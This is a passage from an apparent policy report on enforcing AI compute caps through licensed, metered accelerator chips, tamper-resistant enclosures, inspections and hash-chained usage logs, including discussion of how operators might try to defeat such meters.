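If a check fails, the chip reports an error and does no further computation. If all four succeed, it records the licence number as used and adds the allowance to its meter. The meter counts down as the chip works, and at zero the chip halts and looks for another licence. The chip could store several licences so that work can continue while the owner applies for more.

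Suppose chip 4711 has used licences up to number 12. A file for licence 13 works once. If the owner loads it again, the chip rejects it because 13 is no longer higher than the last number used. The same file fails on chip 4712 because it contains the device number 4711, and if the owner edits that number, the signature no longer matches.

These checks rely on memory and software that the chip's owner might try to alter. If the owner could restore last week's memory, licence 13 would look new again. Petrie therefore prefers to record used licences in fuses, but thinks an existing chip might have only tens or perhaps hundreds to spare. If a chip had 100 spare fuses and a working life of five years, each licence would have to cover about 18 days. The owner might also try to install different firmware, the built-in software that would run the checks. Secure boot rejects firmware that the chip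 maker has not signed, and rollback protection rejects signed versions older than a stored minimum. Nvidia's public documents indicate that the H100 has both.

No check in the table prevents an owner from hoarding genuine licences. An owner with twenty unused six-day licences for each chip could keep running the chips for almost four months after the issuer stopped signing new ones. Petrie suggests that, before granting more licences, the issuer demand attestation, a statement signed by the chip, that it has used its earlier ones. O'Gara and colleagues suggest putting a tamper-resistant clock on the chip so that licences can expire on a set date.

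*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a later design with a different way to prevent licence reuse. The chip generates a random 128-bit number, the owner sends it to the issuer, and the issuer signs a licence that is valid only for that number. The chance of the number repeating is negligible, so old licences are useless and the chip doesn't need to keep a record of them. However, the allowance resets to zero whenever the chip powers up, so each restart requires a new exchange with the issuer.

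The chip doesn't have to stop completely at zero. Ansari describes a RAND version in which an unlicensed chip falls to 1% of its normal performance. Whether 1% is low enough depends on the cap. At that speed, the cluster of 100,000 H100s from the earlier examples would need eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP, but only about a month to reach the 10^24 FLOP at which the MIRI treaty would ban training runs.

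For a usage cap, the most valuable result of the cycle is the issuer's own record of signed licences. The total usage the issuer has granted a company is an upper limit on what the company's licensed chips have done, and it doesn't depend on the usage log. This limit holds only if nobody has defeated the meter or stolen the signing key. The total also can't show whether the chips were used for training or inference, because both use up a licence in the same way.

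### The case for clock cycles

Clock cycles are easy to count, and they suited Petrie's licences for three other reasons. They are the closest measure of how long a chip has been in use, which keeps the regulation simple. The aim was to switch chips on or off, which doesn't require a fine measurement. And most chips probably have several clocks, so the firmware could compare them and treat a disagreement as a sign of tampering. Petrie would have the chip discard its remaining allowance if the readings conflict, because without a penalty an attacker could keep trying.

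A coarse measure, such as a count of cycles, works better for export controls than for a usage cap. Export controls aim to stop a smuggled chip from doing any work, so it hardly matters how much arithmetic each cycle represents. Under a cap, lawful users with better software would do more arithmetic per cycle and so get more training from the same licence.

A regulator could still count each licence as if the chip ran at its full rated speed, as it could with hours. A licence for 10^15 cycles covers at most about 10^21 FLOP at the H100's full 8-bit speed, again assuming two billion cycles a second. For a first version, using that ceiling seems better than waiting for a trustworthy FLOP counter.

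### Three ways to build it

Ansari compares three designs. The cheapest adds logic to a chip's existing counters to compare their readings with the maximum in a licence. Ansari considers this design the weakest against a determined cheat, because firmware can access the counters and their designers never meant them to resist tampering by the chip's owner. Petrie's firmware scheme is close to this design, since it uses only existing hardware.

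Petrie's 2025 design spreads enforcement over thousands of small security blocks. Each block has its own random number generator, signature checker and allowance, and each controls a simple operation that the chip needs. For example, a block might contain the switch that sends data left or right according to the first digit of its address. If the block's allowance reaches zero, the switch stops working and the chip's results become useless. Attackers usually need to find only one weakness, but here they would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control.

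The blocks would take up little space. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie estimates that a whole block would need under 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would need fewer than 400 million transistors, less than 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. The blocks hold only the public key, so an attacker who scanned one would find no secrets.

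Petrie would also put several kinds of block on the same chip, in case someone finds a flaw in one kind. One kind uses no cryptography. The factory stores 10,000 secret bits in the block and gives the issuer a copy, and each licence must include 50 of them, which the block chooses at random. After a hundred licences, an eavesdropper would have seen at most half the bits and would have to guess about 25 more to fake a licence. That would take some 33 million attempts, or about a year if the block allowed one attempt a second.

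The administrative load is heavier than one would expect from the transistor count. Petrie assumes two licences per block per day. For 100,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each, the issuer would have to sign two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second.

The third design, which Petrie and others call FlexHEG (Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee), puts the checks in a separate guarantee processor. According to Ansari, the processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, inside a protected enclosure, and monitors the instructions and data going in and out. Its records could show how much compute a training run used, which data went into it, or that the operator did not carry out a certain kind of work. Its designers recommend open-source security components so that all sides can inspect the logic.

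| Design | Cost | Main weak point | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted performance counters | Lowest, since the counters exist | Firmware can reach the counters | Could come first, where operators cooperate |
| Embedded security blocks | About 0.5% of the chip's area, plus redesign | No single point on the chip, but blocks lie exposed and depend on the issuer's keys | Detailed circuit proposal |
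| FlexHEG | An extra processor and enclosure; effect on speed unknown | One processor in one enclosure | Architecture only; strong physical security could take several years |

Ansari favours adapted counters for domestic rules and guarantee processors for international agreements. The domestic approach depends on operators cooperating, which they are less likely to do under a cap. The embedded blocks suit a plain company-wide cap fairly well, because enforcing one only requires counting compute and stopping its use at the limit. A cap that exempts inference requires a device that can identify what the chip is doing, and of the three, only FlexHEG is meant to do that.

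All of this comes from design studies. Petrie obtained the area figure by adding up the sizes of published circuits. That is good evidence that the blocks would fit, but it doesn't show that they would work for years in a hot, busy accelerator without halting it by mistake. Such mistakes would be expensive because the chips in a training run depend on one another. If a licensing fault halted each chip only once in ten years, a cluster of 100,000 chips would lose one about every 53 minutes. O'Gara and colleagues raise the same worry about false tampering alarms. Only a trial on a large cluster could measure how often these errors happen.

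### How soon it could be ready

In 2024 Petrie estimated that a firmware-only proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six, and that licensing could reach existing chips within a year. Two years later, Ansari's survey quoted more sceptical assessments. One found no functional prototypes of on-chip mechanisms, and another called remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative". These judgements are partly compatible, because Petrie was describing firmware and acknowledged that it would fail against some physical attacks, while the sceptics had sturdier hardware in mind. Still, nobody appears to have publicly completed the six-month project in those two years, probably more for lack of a customer than for lack of a technique. Petrie expected chip makers to adopt licensing if it let them sell to buyers whom export controls would otherwise exclude.

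Ansari relies on an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the hardware, and that the new chips would take four more years to become widespread. If the firms began in January 2027, they would finish between the middle of 2028 and the end of 2030, and most of the world's AI computing would not run on metered chips until between 2032 and 2034. Ansari adds that the scheme depends on a handful of companies making nearly all advanced chips, which may no longer be true by then.

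Software licences for hardware features have a commercial precedent. Under its Intel On Demand scheme, Intel has sold processors with some functions locked, and customers buy a licence to unlock them. This shows that a chip maker can ship chips whose functions depend on a digital permission, and that some customers will accept it. But the licences covered only extra functions, and the processors worked without them. An AI company would also have a stronger motive to break a usage meter, since it might gain months on its rivals, while an Intel customer who broke the lock would only have saved a fee. A lack of well-known break-ins would therefore give a regulator little evidence that a usage meter would be secure.

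Attestation has advanced further than metering. The H100 has keys fused into it at the factory and can sign a report on its own firmware for a separate processor to verify. Nvidia designed this so that cloud customers could trust the machines they rent. The version Ansari describes didn't cover jobs that run on several GPUs at once, though Nvidia had said a later generation would. A simple cap doesn't need multi-GPU attestation, because each chip can meter its own work and the issuer can add up the results. But to enforce a limit on each training run, the verifier would need proof of which chips had worked together.

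### Vendor telemetry

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the closest thing to a meter that a vendor has put into wide use, although it doesn't limit usage. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that customers install an open-source, read-only program on their servers, and that this program sends data from the GPUs to a cloud service run by Nvidia. On the two newest GPU generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it also uses attestation to confirm that the components are genuine and their configuration is intact. Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026.

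On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out accelerators. The purpose of the requirement is to show American export officials where the chips are. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, which is about the size of one modern training cluster, and that Nvidia has disclosed no penalty for customers who fail to comply. Nvidia has not given a start date either, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

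Voltgrid News adds that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy of locating a chip at about 20 miles at best. Researchers usually propose locating a chip by timing its replies. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, the chip returns a signed reply, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. An owner can't easily shorten the delay but can lengthen it, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest that the regulator assume the worst if it is suspiciously long. An accuracy of 20 miles is usually enough to identify the country a chip is in, but not the building an inspector should visit.

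Fleet Intelligence cannot stop a chip, and it has two other weaknesses as a basis for a compute cap. The program runs on a server that the operator controls, so the operator could switch it off or hide a machine from it, though a chip that stopped reporting might at least prompt a question. The data also go to Nvidia, whose revenue comes from the companies it would be reporting on. The vendors of lorry drivers' logging devices were in much the same position. Petrie makes a related argument that chip makers should not decide who gets a licence, because they would fear bad publicity whenever they refused one.

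### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon require some of this by law. Sponsors introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop advanced chips from reaching China through other countries. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, the same month the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle chips worth billions of dollars.

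Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, quotes the committee's text in a critical post, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The Act would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips exported or transferred abroad. The term covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including periodic audits at the customer's site. Rehman objects that "periodic" doesn't mean unannounced. Berkshire Power's managers exploited the same weakness.

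In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, later said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays the claim from MIT Technology Review, says Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's announcement about neoclouds two weeks later makes Foster's account easier to believe.

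The bill had not become law by early December 2026, but its prospects were good. A scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive had increased pressure from both parties for tighter chip controls (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, the last legislator who had to consent, agreed to include the bill in the annual defence package. Congress has passed that package every year for half a century (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

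The Act would do little directly to enforce a usage cap, because it covers where chips are rather than how much they run. It also leaves out chips that stay in the United States, where many of the largest clusters are. The committee's text calls only for techniques that are feasible when the Act takes effect, so it gives chip makers no reason to develop a secure meter, though it directs the Commerce Department to study further safeguards. A law that made attestation and reliable chip identity common would establish two parts of the licence cycle, and legislators could add a meter later.

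### Who could switch the chips off

A chip that stops working without a licence gives power to whoever signs the licences. Ansari regards this political problem as the main obstacle to remote shut-off. A government that could disable chips in other countries would have power over their companies, public services and armed forces, and many states would refuse to buy such chips if they had a choice.

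In the 1990s the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls but let officials with legal authority listen in using a government-held key. Critics said it threatened privacy and found weaknesses in the technology, and the chip never came into wide use. A usage licence is less intrusive, because the issuer needs to see only device numbers and allowances. An owner whose chips have no internet connection could apply for one by email. The Clipper chip is a closer precedent for schemes in which chips report what they are computing. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips could apply agreed rules locally and report nothing, and that chip makers could publish the design of the mechanism.

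The usual answer to fears that one party would control the licences is to require signatures from several. Petrie suggests that each licence might need the signatures of several regulators, for example two-thirds of an approved group, and the FlexHEG designers propose requiring all or a majority of a set of governments to sign. This protects well against theft, because a thief with one key could not produce a valid licence.

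Sharing the power to license chips among governments protects less well against shut-off, because a chip stops when it doesn't receive a licence. If nine governments share the power and six must sign, any four can stop every chip by refusing. If all nine must sign, any one of them can. Requiring only three signatures would make shut-off harder, since seven governments would have to refuse, but any three could then license whatever they liked. With a bare majority, it takes five governments to grant a licence and five to block one. Raising the number of required signatures always makes licences harder to grant and easier to withhold, so states that worry mainly about being cut off will want a lower number than states that worry mainly about cheating. Ansari rates shared control of training runs as speculative, with no prototype and no settled answer for what happens when a signatory fails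 to respond.

If an accident or attack destroyed every copy of the keys, all the chips would stop permanently once their licences ran out, so Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several countries. Using different keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage if a key were stolen. In case the network fails, he would make licences last for days and, in an emergency, let people send them by satellite link or on a physical drive.

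Longer licences protect the operator but delay any shut-off. During a six-day licence, the 100,000 H100s could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. A regulator who thought one week of training dangerous would have to issue licences that last only hours, and then a short network failure could halt the whole cluster.

### Chips already sold

New hardware would not affect the accelerators already in use, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that this stock grows with every year of delay. They therefore regard mechanisms that regulators can add to existing chips as especially valuable. Petrie's firmware scheme is the main candidate. The owner would install an update and raise the chip's minimum firmware version to prevent older firmware from running, and the chip would then attest to both changes.

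Owners have little reason to install an update that lets someone else switch off their machines. Petrie suggests that where governments can't compel them to install it, the update could be a condition of the warranty or of easy approval for future chip purchases. Both would influence a company that wants to keep buying the latest hardware, but one with enough chips for a single forbidden training run might do without the warranty.

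If one signed firmware release contains a flaw, any chip that still accepts that release can go on running it, so the regulator has to make owners raise the minimum version their chips accept after every repair. A thief with the chip maker's signing key, or a dishonest employee, could produce firmware that looks genuine but ignores the meter. A physical attack that a hardened chip might withstand could also defeat a meter built in firmware, although Petrie expects such attacks to be difficult to repeat across thousands of chips.

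Old chips matter most in the first years of a cap, before faster ones replace them. O'Gara and colleagues assume a working life of around three years. An operator that kept 10,000 H100s out of the update programme and ran them continuously at 40% utilisation would reach 10^26 FLOP in a little under ten months, and the issuer's licence records would not show any of this computation.

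## Protecting meters against tampering

An operator could try to defeat the meters on its chips by changing the count, disabling the circuit that stops the chip, or copying the secret key the chip uses to sign its reports. A copied key is probably the worst of these for a verifier, because the operator could then sign reports with any figure and they would look genuine.

### Levels of protection

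Proposals for compute limits often call for "tamper-proof" hardware without saying whom it has to withstand. O'Gara and colleagues define the terms more carefully.

| Term | Meaning | Example for a usage meter |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident | Doesn't prevent interference, but lets an inspector notice it quickly and cheaply | A seal that breaks when someone opens the server |
| Tamper-resistant | Makes interference cost more than some, but not all, relevant attackers can pay | Meter circuits deep inside the chip |
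| Tamper-respondent | Reacts when it detects interference | An enclosure that erases the chip's keys |
| Tamper-proof | Makes interference impossible within the means of any relevant attacker | None known for AI accelerators |

By this definition, whether a device is tamper-proof depends on who might attack it. The same enclosure could be tamper-proof under a domestic cap on companies and only tamper-resistant under a treaty between rival states. A device can also have more than one of these properties. If an enclosure erases its keys when someone opens it, the missing keys also give an inspector evidence of tampering.

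### Security designed for an honest owner

The closest thing to a protected meter on sale today is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that shields a program and its data from the rest of the machine. A TEE can also attest to which program it is running. Cloud companies offer TEEs to customers who don't want the cloud company to see their data. Under a compute cap, the verifier would similarly run a metering program on the operator's machine.

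*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a technical introduction to AMD's version, explains that the design assumes the software managing the machine is hostile, but trusts whoever physically hosts the machine not to attack the hardware. In a cloud, the same company usually does both, so the design trusts a company whose software it assumes is hostile. That may be reasonable for a cloud company that wants to keep its customers, but under a compute cap, the host has the most reason to attack the hardware.

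The design also lets the host stop the protected program at any time. A verifier could count the missing hours as if the chips had run at their full rated speed. Nvidia's H100 has a TEE on the accelerator itself, but according to a RAND report that Ansari quotes, its security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

TEEs have a poor record even against some attackers they were meant to stop. Ansari lists a series of older failures in Intel's SGX, including Foreshadow, Plundervolt and SGAxe. Asad and colleagues cite three more recent ones, BadRAM, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, which researchers published between late 2024 and late 2025 and which defeated current designs through physical access. Four further results followed in 2026:

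- In January, The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reported a flaw that let whoever controlled the host run their own code inside a protected machine, which AMD rated as medium severity.
- In April, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed a flaw that let a cloud host read protected memory and forge attestation reports without touching the hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*.
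- In July, SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reported that a customer could verify a genuine machine and still end up sending data to a compromised one.
- In September, The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) described an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP and two Intel equivalents, for someone with control of the server and physical access to it.

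Fabricked is the most worrying of these for a compute cap, because it lets an attacker forge the statement a verifier would rely on, without needing a laboratory. AMD has issued firmware updates, but a verifier would have to reject reports from machines without them. The researchers told AMD in August 2025, about eight months before the attack became public, and during that time a verifier could have accepted reports that a few people already knew how to forge.

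Most of these failures affect ordinary processors rather than accelerators, but they still matter because a processor's TEE verifies the H100's attestation reports. Researchers found the flaws by searching for them, so the findings don't show how often anyone has used such flaws in practice.

### Who might attack a meter

Ansari argues that nobody can judge a meter's security without saying who the attacker is, and distinguishes three classes of attacker by their resources.

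| Attacker | Exposed part | Could the attack spread to thousands of chips? | Proposed defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial operator | Firmware and the software that checks licences | Yes, if the flaw is in software that the chips share | Signed firmware and keys fused into the chip at the factory |
| Well-resourced non-state group | Small circuits that check licences or hold the count | Only to selected chips, because each needs physical work | Hardened circuits, or a protected enclosure around the chip |
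| State | The inside of the chip, and the supply chain | Not chip by chip, but sabotage at the factory could affect a whole production run | Inspection, dissection of sample chips, and checks against the chip registry |

Ansari thinks that techniques already used in leading chips can, in principle, manage attacks by commercial operators. That seems a little optimistic after Fabricked. Companies have fewer resources than states, but once somebody finds a software flaw, exploiting it on the next 10,000 chips takes almost no extra work.

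Ansari's main worry about non-state groups concerns Petrie's embedded security blocks. Ansari doubts that blocks of about 40,000 transistors have enough room for protection against physical interference, which has taken considerable space and power in smart cards and payment terminals. Space alone may not be a serious obstacle, because even if protection tripled the size of every block, 10,000 of them would use only 1.5% of an H100's transistors. The design work is probably harder, because the same small circuit would have to resist several kinds of interference at once.

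States have laboratories that can open a chip and read or alter its circuits. Ansari thinks such attacks matter less than they seem to, because treating thousands of chips one at a time would be uneconomic even for a state. This argument is weaker for lower caps, which an operator can exceed with fewer altered chips. At 40% utilisation, an operator would need about 8,000 altered H100s to reach 10^26 FLOP in a year, but only 80 to reach 10^24, the limit in the MIRI treaty, and a laboratory might well manage that many.

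These classes will also shift. O'Gara and colleagues point out that the microscopes and ion-beam tools used in such work are getting cheaper, so techniques that only states can afford now may become available to others. Accelerators' short working life helps the defender, because an attacker may have to start again with each new generation.

### Firmware and enclosures

Signed firmware is the quickest defence to deploy because chips such as the H100 already reject firmware that their maker hasn't signed. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) warns that physical interference can sometimes make a chip accept unsigned firmware, unless its designers have protected it against such interference.

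An enclosure is meant to keep an attacker's tools away from the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes one that would hold the AI chip, its memory and the FlexHEG guarantee processor. In one design, a fine conductive mesh runs through the walls, and a circuit continuously measures its electrical resistance or capacitance. Cutting or drilling through the wall changes the reading. Another design fills the enclosure with radio waves and detects changes in how they reflect. Extra sensors can detect unusual temperatures, voltages or radiation.

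If a reading is abnormal, the enclosure erases the chip's secret keys, so the chip can no longer sign reports or prove its identity. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip regularly send a message that all is well, so that the verifier knows to investigate when the messages stop.

A chip can still compute after its signing key is erased, so an operator who no longer cared about reports could keep using it. To prevent this, the designer can make the chip unable to start without one of the erased keys, or have the enclosure destroy the chip. Petrie and Aarne describe capacitors that would send a damaging voltage through the chip, which engineers might be able to add to existing designs. They also describe tiny one-time switches spread throughout the chip, which would be harder to bypass but would have to be designed in from the start.

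The sensors need power even when the server is off, or an attacker could unplug it before tampering. O'Gara and colleagues propose a battery inside the enclosure that lasts through shipping and storage. An alternative is a physically unclonable function, which derives the chip's key from measurements of small manufacturing variations in the enclosure. If someone damages the wall, the measurements change and the chip can't reproduce its key. This works without a battery, but Petrie and Aarne note that deriving the key may take seconds, while some attacks require a response within milliseconds. A combined design could derive the key at start-up and then use active sensors.

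Banks and governments already use tamper-sensing enclosures to protect small devices that store cryptographic keys. Petrie and Aarne count four products, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for such devices. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although researchers did break an older IBM model. The makers publish little about how the protection works, so outsiders can't easily judge it. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best enclosures, though the cost per device is unknown.

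AI chips are much harder to enclose, because they use far more power and exchange far more data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists tamper-proof server enclosures among the things engineers still have to design and manufacture. According to Ansari, as of April 2026 nobody had tested FlexHEG or Petrie's security blocks against physical attack.

### Seals, cameras and sample chips

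Seals and cameras are simpler protections that are available sooner. A seal across a server's casing shows whether anyone has opened it, and a camera records who came near. Petrie and Aarne consider both fairly easy to adapt from the monitoring of nuclear materials, and most data centres already have cameras. They also mention that people can apparently defeat some Cold War seals. A technician might replace one seal unnoticed, but replacing thousands in view of cameras would be much harder.

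The verifier would have to control the cameras and seals, because footage that the operator can edit proves little, and a seal is only as reliable as the person who fits it, as with tachographs.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, combines several methods. Ansari lists accounts of declared material, site visits, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. Inspectors compare the amount of material in a site's accounts with what they find. If they then seal a container and leave a camera running, they can check the seal and the footage next time instead of measuring everything again. Environmental samples and satellite images can point to activity the state never declared.

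An inspection system for compute would start with a registry of chips. Inspectors would count the chips at a site, compare them with the registry, seal the servers and return without warning. According to an assessment that Ansari cites, periodic inspections of data centres are possible with existing technology.

Seals and cameras can't reveal a chip that someone altered before it reached the data centre. To find those, inspectors could take random chips, cut them open and compare their circuits with the approved design. The number they would have to destroy depends on how many chips the operator has altered. If the altered share is f and the inspectors dissect n chips, then

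chance of missing every altered chip ≈ (1 − f)^n

Suppose 8,000 chips in a cluster of 100,000 are altered, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in a year. Inspectors who dissected 36 chips at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. If only 80 were altered, enough for 10^24 FLOP, they would have to destroy about 3,700 chips for the same chance, which no operator would accept. Sampling therefore destroys few chips under a high limit but is nearly useless on its own under a low one.

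The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognise an altered chip when they see one. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the complexity of modern chips makes hidden changes harder to find, and Baker and colleagues list comparing a scanned chip with its design as an unsolved problem. Ansari cites a framework by Brundage and colleagues whose strictest level of auditing includes short-notice visits and destructive tests of sample hardware, but they say that level is not yet feasible.

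### Is evidence of tampering enough?

Ansari argues that a meter need not be tamper-proof. It need only make cheating cost companies and non-state groups more than compliance would, and leave evidence if a state tampers with its own chips. The threat of losing access to new chips, or of a rival abandoning the agreement, should deter the state. Ansari models this approach on the IAEA.

Tampering is harder to remedy with compute meters than with seals on nuclear material. An inspector who finds a broken seal on a container of uranium can measure the uranium again, and if it is all there, the broken seal hardly matters. Computation leaves nothing comparable to measure, so a verifier who finds an opened meter would have to assume that the chip had run at full speed since the last inspection, or reconstruct its use from other records.

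Evidence of tampering also has to arrive before the training run ends. The cluster of 100,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, so an inspector who came every three months might arrive two months too late. Confiscating the chips would not remove the finished model. An operator who altered only 8,000 chips would need a full year, and the same inspector would have several chances to find them. Regular messages from each chip could shorten the delay to hours if the enclosure erased the keys before anyone could copy them.

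O'Gara and colleagues use a classification by Aarne and others that separates attackers who will spend heavily but want to stay hidden from those who don't mind being caught. Evidence of tampering can deter the first group, but not an attacker who expects a decisive advantage from a single training run. For this reason, Petrie and Aarne accept tamper-evident hardware for checking what an operator has done, but for promises to respect a future limit, they want hardware that disables the accelerator.

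Someone also has to impose the penalty. As Ansari notes, the IAEA works with the consent of its member states and can't shut down a nuclear plant. An AI inspectorate would probably have the same limits and depend on governments to act on what it found.

Evidence of tampering is probably enough to enforce a domestic cap on companies that need new chips every few years and answer to a court. It is much weaker against a government racing a rival. A cap on such a government would need hardware that disables itself when tampered with, which is the option furthest from being ready.

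### Heat, repairs and false alarms

An enclosure must release heat while keeping tools from reaching the chip. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, about as much as a small electric heater. Fans need openings in the enclosure wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling these with metal-coated foam, which lets air through but leaves no straight path to the chip. With liquid cooling, the coolant could stay in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop outside.

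Repairs are another problem, because technicians would ideally never open an enclosure. Enclosing a whole rack is easier than enclosing each chip, but makes a failure inside the enclosure more likely. Petrie and Aarne suggest building in spare chips. Assuming that 5% of chips fail each year, a rack of 72 would lose about eleven in three years. The owner would have to replace these anyway, but would now have to buy the replacements in advance and leave them idle. Petrie and Aarne guess that extra costs of 1% to 2% would already be a significant burden in ordinary circumstances, and that the figure might rise to 5% if regulation required the enclosures.

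False alarms could cost more, and nobody appears to have measured how often enclosures around AI chips would give them. Suppose that each of 100,000 chips has its own enclosure, and that each enclosure gives one false alarm per century on average:

100,000 enclosures × 0.01 false alarms a year = 1,000 false alarms a year

A thousand false alarms a year is nearly three a day. If each one interrupted training across the cluster for 15 minutes, the operator would lose 250 hours a year, or almost 3% of its computing time. If the enclosure also destroyed the chip each time, the operator would lose 1,000 working chips a year.

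Larger enclosures holding 72 chips each would reduce the number of false alarms. The cluster would need about 1,390 of them and, at the same rate per enclosure, would have only 14 false alarms a year. The interruptions would total three and a half hours a year instead of 250. But each alarm would affect 72 chips, so if the enclosures destroyed their contents when an alarm went off, the cluster would still lose about 1,000 chips a year. A larger enclosure also has more wall and more sensors, which would probably raise its rate of false alarms.

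False alarms also make it somewhat easier for a dishonest operator to hide tampering. If 1,000 are expected in a year, the total would typically vary by about 30 in either direction by chance, so 80 genuine intrusions might be mistaken for an unusually high number of false alarms. The verifier shouldn't let the operator reset or scrap chips that have raised an alarm until it has inspected a random sample of them. If 80 of 1,080 alarms were genuine, inspecting about 40 of the 1,080 chips would give a 95% chance of finding at least one that was tampered with. Without alarms to guide them, inspectors would have to dissect 3,700 chips for the same chance.

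## Checking whether usage logs are true

Even a meter that nobody has tampered with records only total compute, so the verifier still needs the operator's log to learn what the chips were doing. If a cap exempts inference or limits single training runs, an operator can evade it just by falsifying the log.

### Records that operators already keep

Cloud companies' bills are an obvious first check on usage logs. Baker and colleagues call the chip-hour the industry's standard billing metric, and to charge by it, a provider has to record how many chips of each type each customer had, and for how long. These records are fairly trustworthy because a provider would lose money by leaving hours out, and customers would dispute any hours it added. But a bill shows only what a customer rented, not how much the chips were used, since an idle chip costs the customer as much as a busy one. Bills also don't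 cover developers that own their machines.

A developer's cluster usually has a scheduler, a program that decides which jobs run on which chips and when. Its log typically lists each job's number, the user who submitted it, the chips it ran on, and its start and end times. Adding up the entries gives the chip-hours for each project. Engineers use these logs to share machines and to find out why jobs failed, so the recorded chips and times are likely to be accurate. The purpose of a job is much less certain, because the user types in its name, and a job called "evaluation-7" could be a training run. The cluster's administrators can usually also edit the log.

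An operator who wanted to mislead an inspector could alter an accurate entry, write a false one, or run a job outside the scheduler and leave it out of the log. Cryptography is good at detecting altered entries, but false and missing entries are much harder to find.

### Fixing the record with a hash chain

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of digits. The widely used SHA-256 always produces 256 bits. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

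hash 1 = H(entry 1)

hash 2 = H(entry 2, hash 1)

hash 3 = H(entry 3, hash 2)

Each hash therefore depends on every earlier entry. Suppose entry 2 records a job of 9,000 chip-hours, and the operator sends the newest hash to the verifier every midnight. A month later, the operator changes the entry to 4,000. This changes hash 2 and every hash after it. When the verifier recalculates the chain from the log, the results no longer match the hashes it received during that month.

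The verifier's copy is essential because the operator could alter the log and recompute the whole chain in moments to make it consistent again. Even with that copy, the operator can still edit anything written since the last midnight. Sending a hash every hour would shorten that period and add almost no overhead.

The hashes reveal very little about the operator's work. Someone might guess a short entry by hashing every likely version of it, but the operator can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each entry. The operator can therefore commit to a detailed log every day and later show the verifier only the entries the verifier requests.

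A hash chain preserves a false entry just as well as a true one. If the operator records a false figure on the day of the job, every later check of the chain will still succeed. The chain also can't reveal a job that was never logged.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

Compute accounting can reveal missing work, because the operator has to explain every available chip-hour, and whatever the verifier can't confirm counts as possibly hidden. A cluster of 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and its account might look like this:

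| Declared use | Chip-hours | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| One large training run | 40 million | Re-run parts of it |
| Inference for customers | 22 million | Re-run a sample of requests; compare invoices |
| Small experiments | 5 million | Re-run some of them |
| Idle time and repairs | 3 million | Electricity meters and repair records |
| Unassigned | 2 million | None |

At 40% utilisation, the unassigned 2 million chip-hours could provide 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP. That is small beside the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the American state laws but nearly three times the limit in the MIRI treaty. If the verifier also couldn't check the small experiments, 7 million chip-hours would be in doubt, enough for about 10^25 FLOP. Unassigned chip-hours also add up from month to month, so the verifier has to keep a running total.

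The verifier needs to know how many chip-hours a declared job should have taken. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. In Scher and Thiergart's example, an operator declares 10^25 FLOP for a training run, but the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The extra 0.5 × 10^25 FLOP could come from honest recalculation or from a second, undeclared job.

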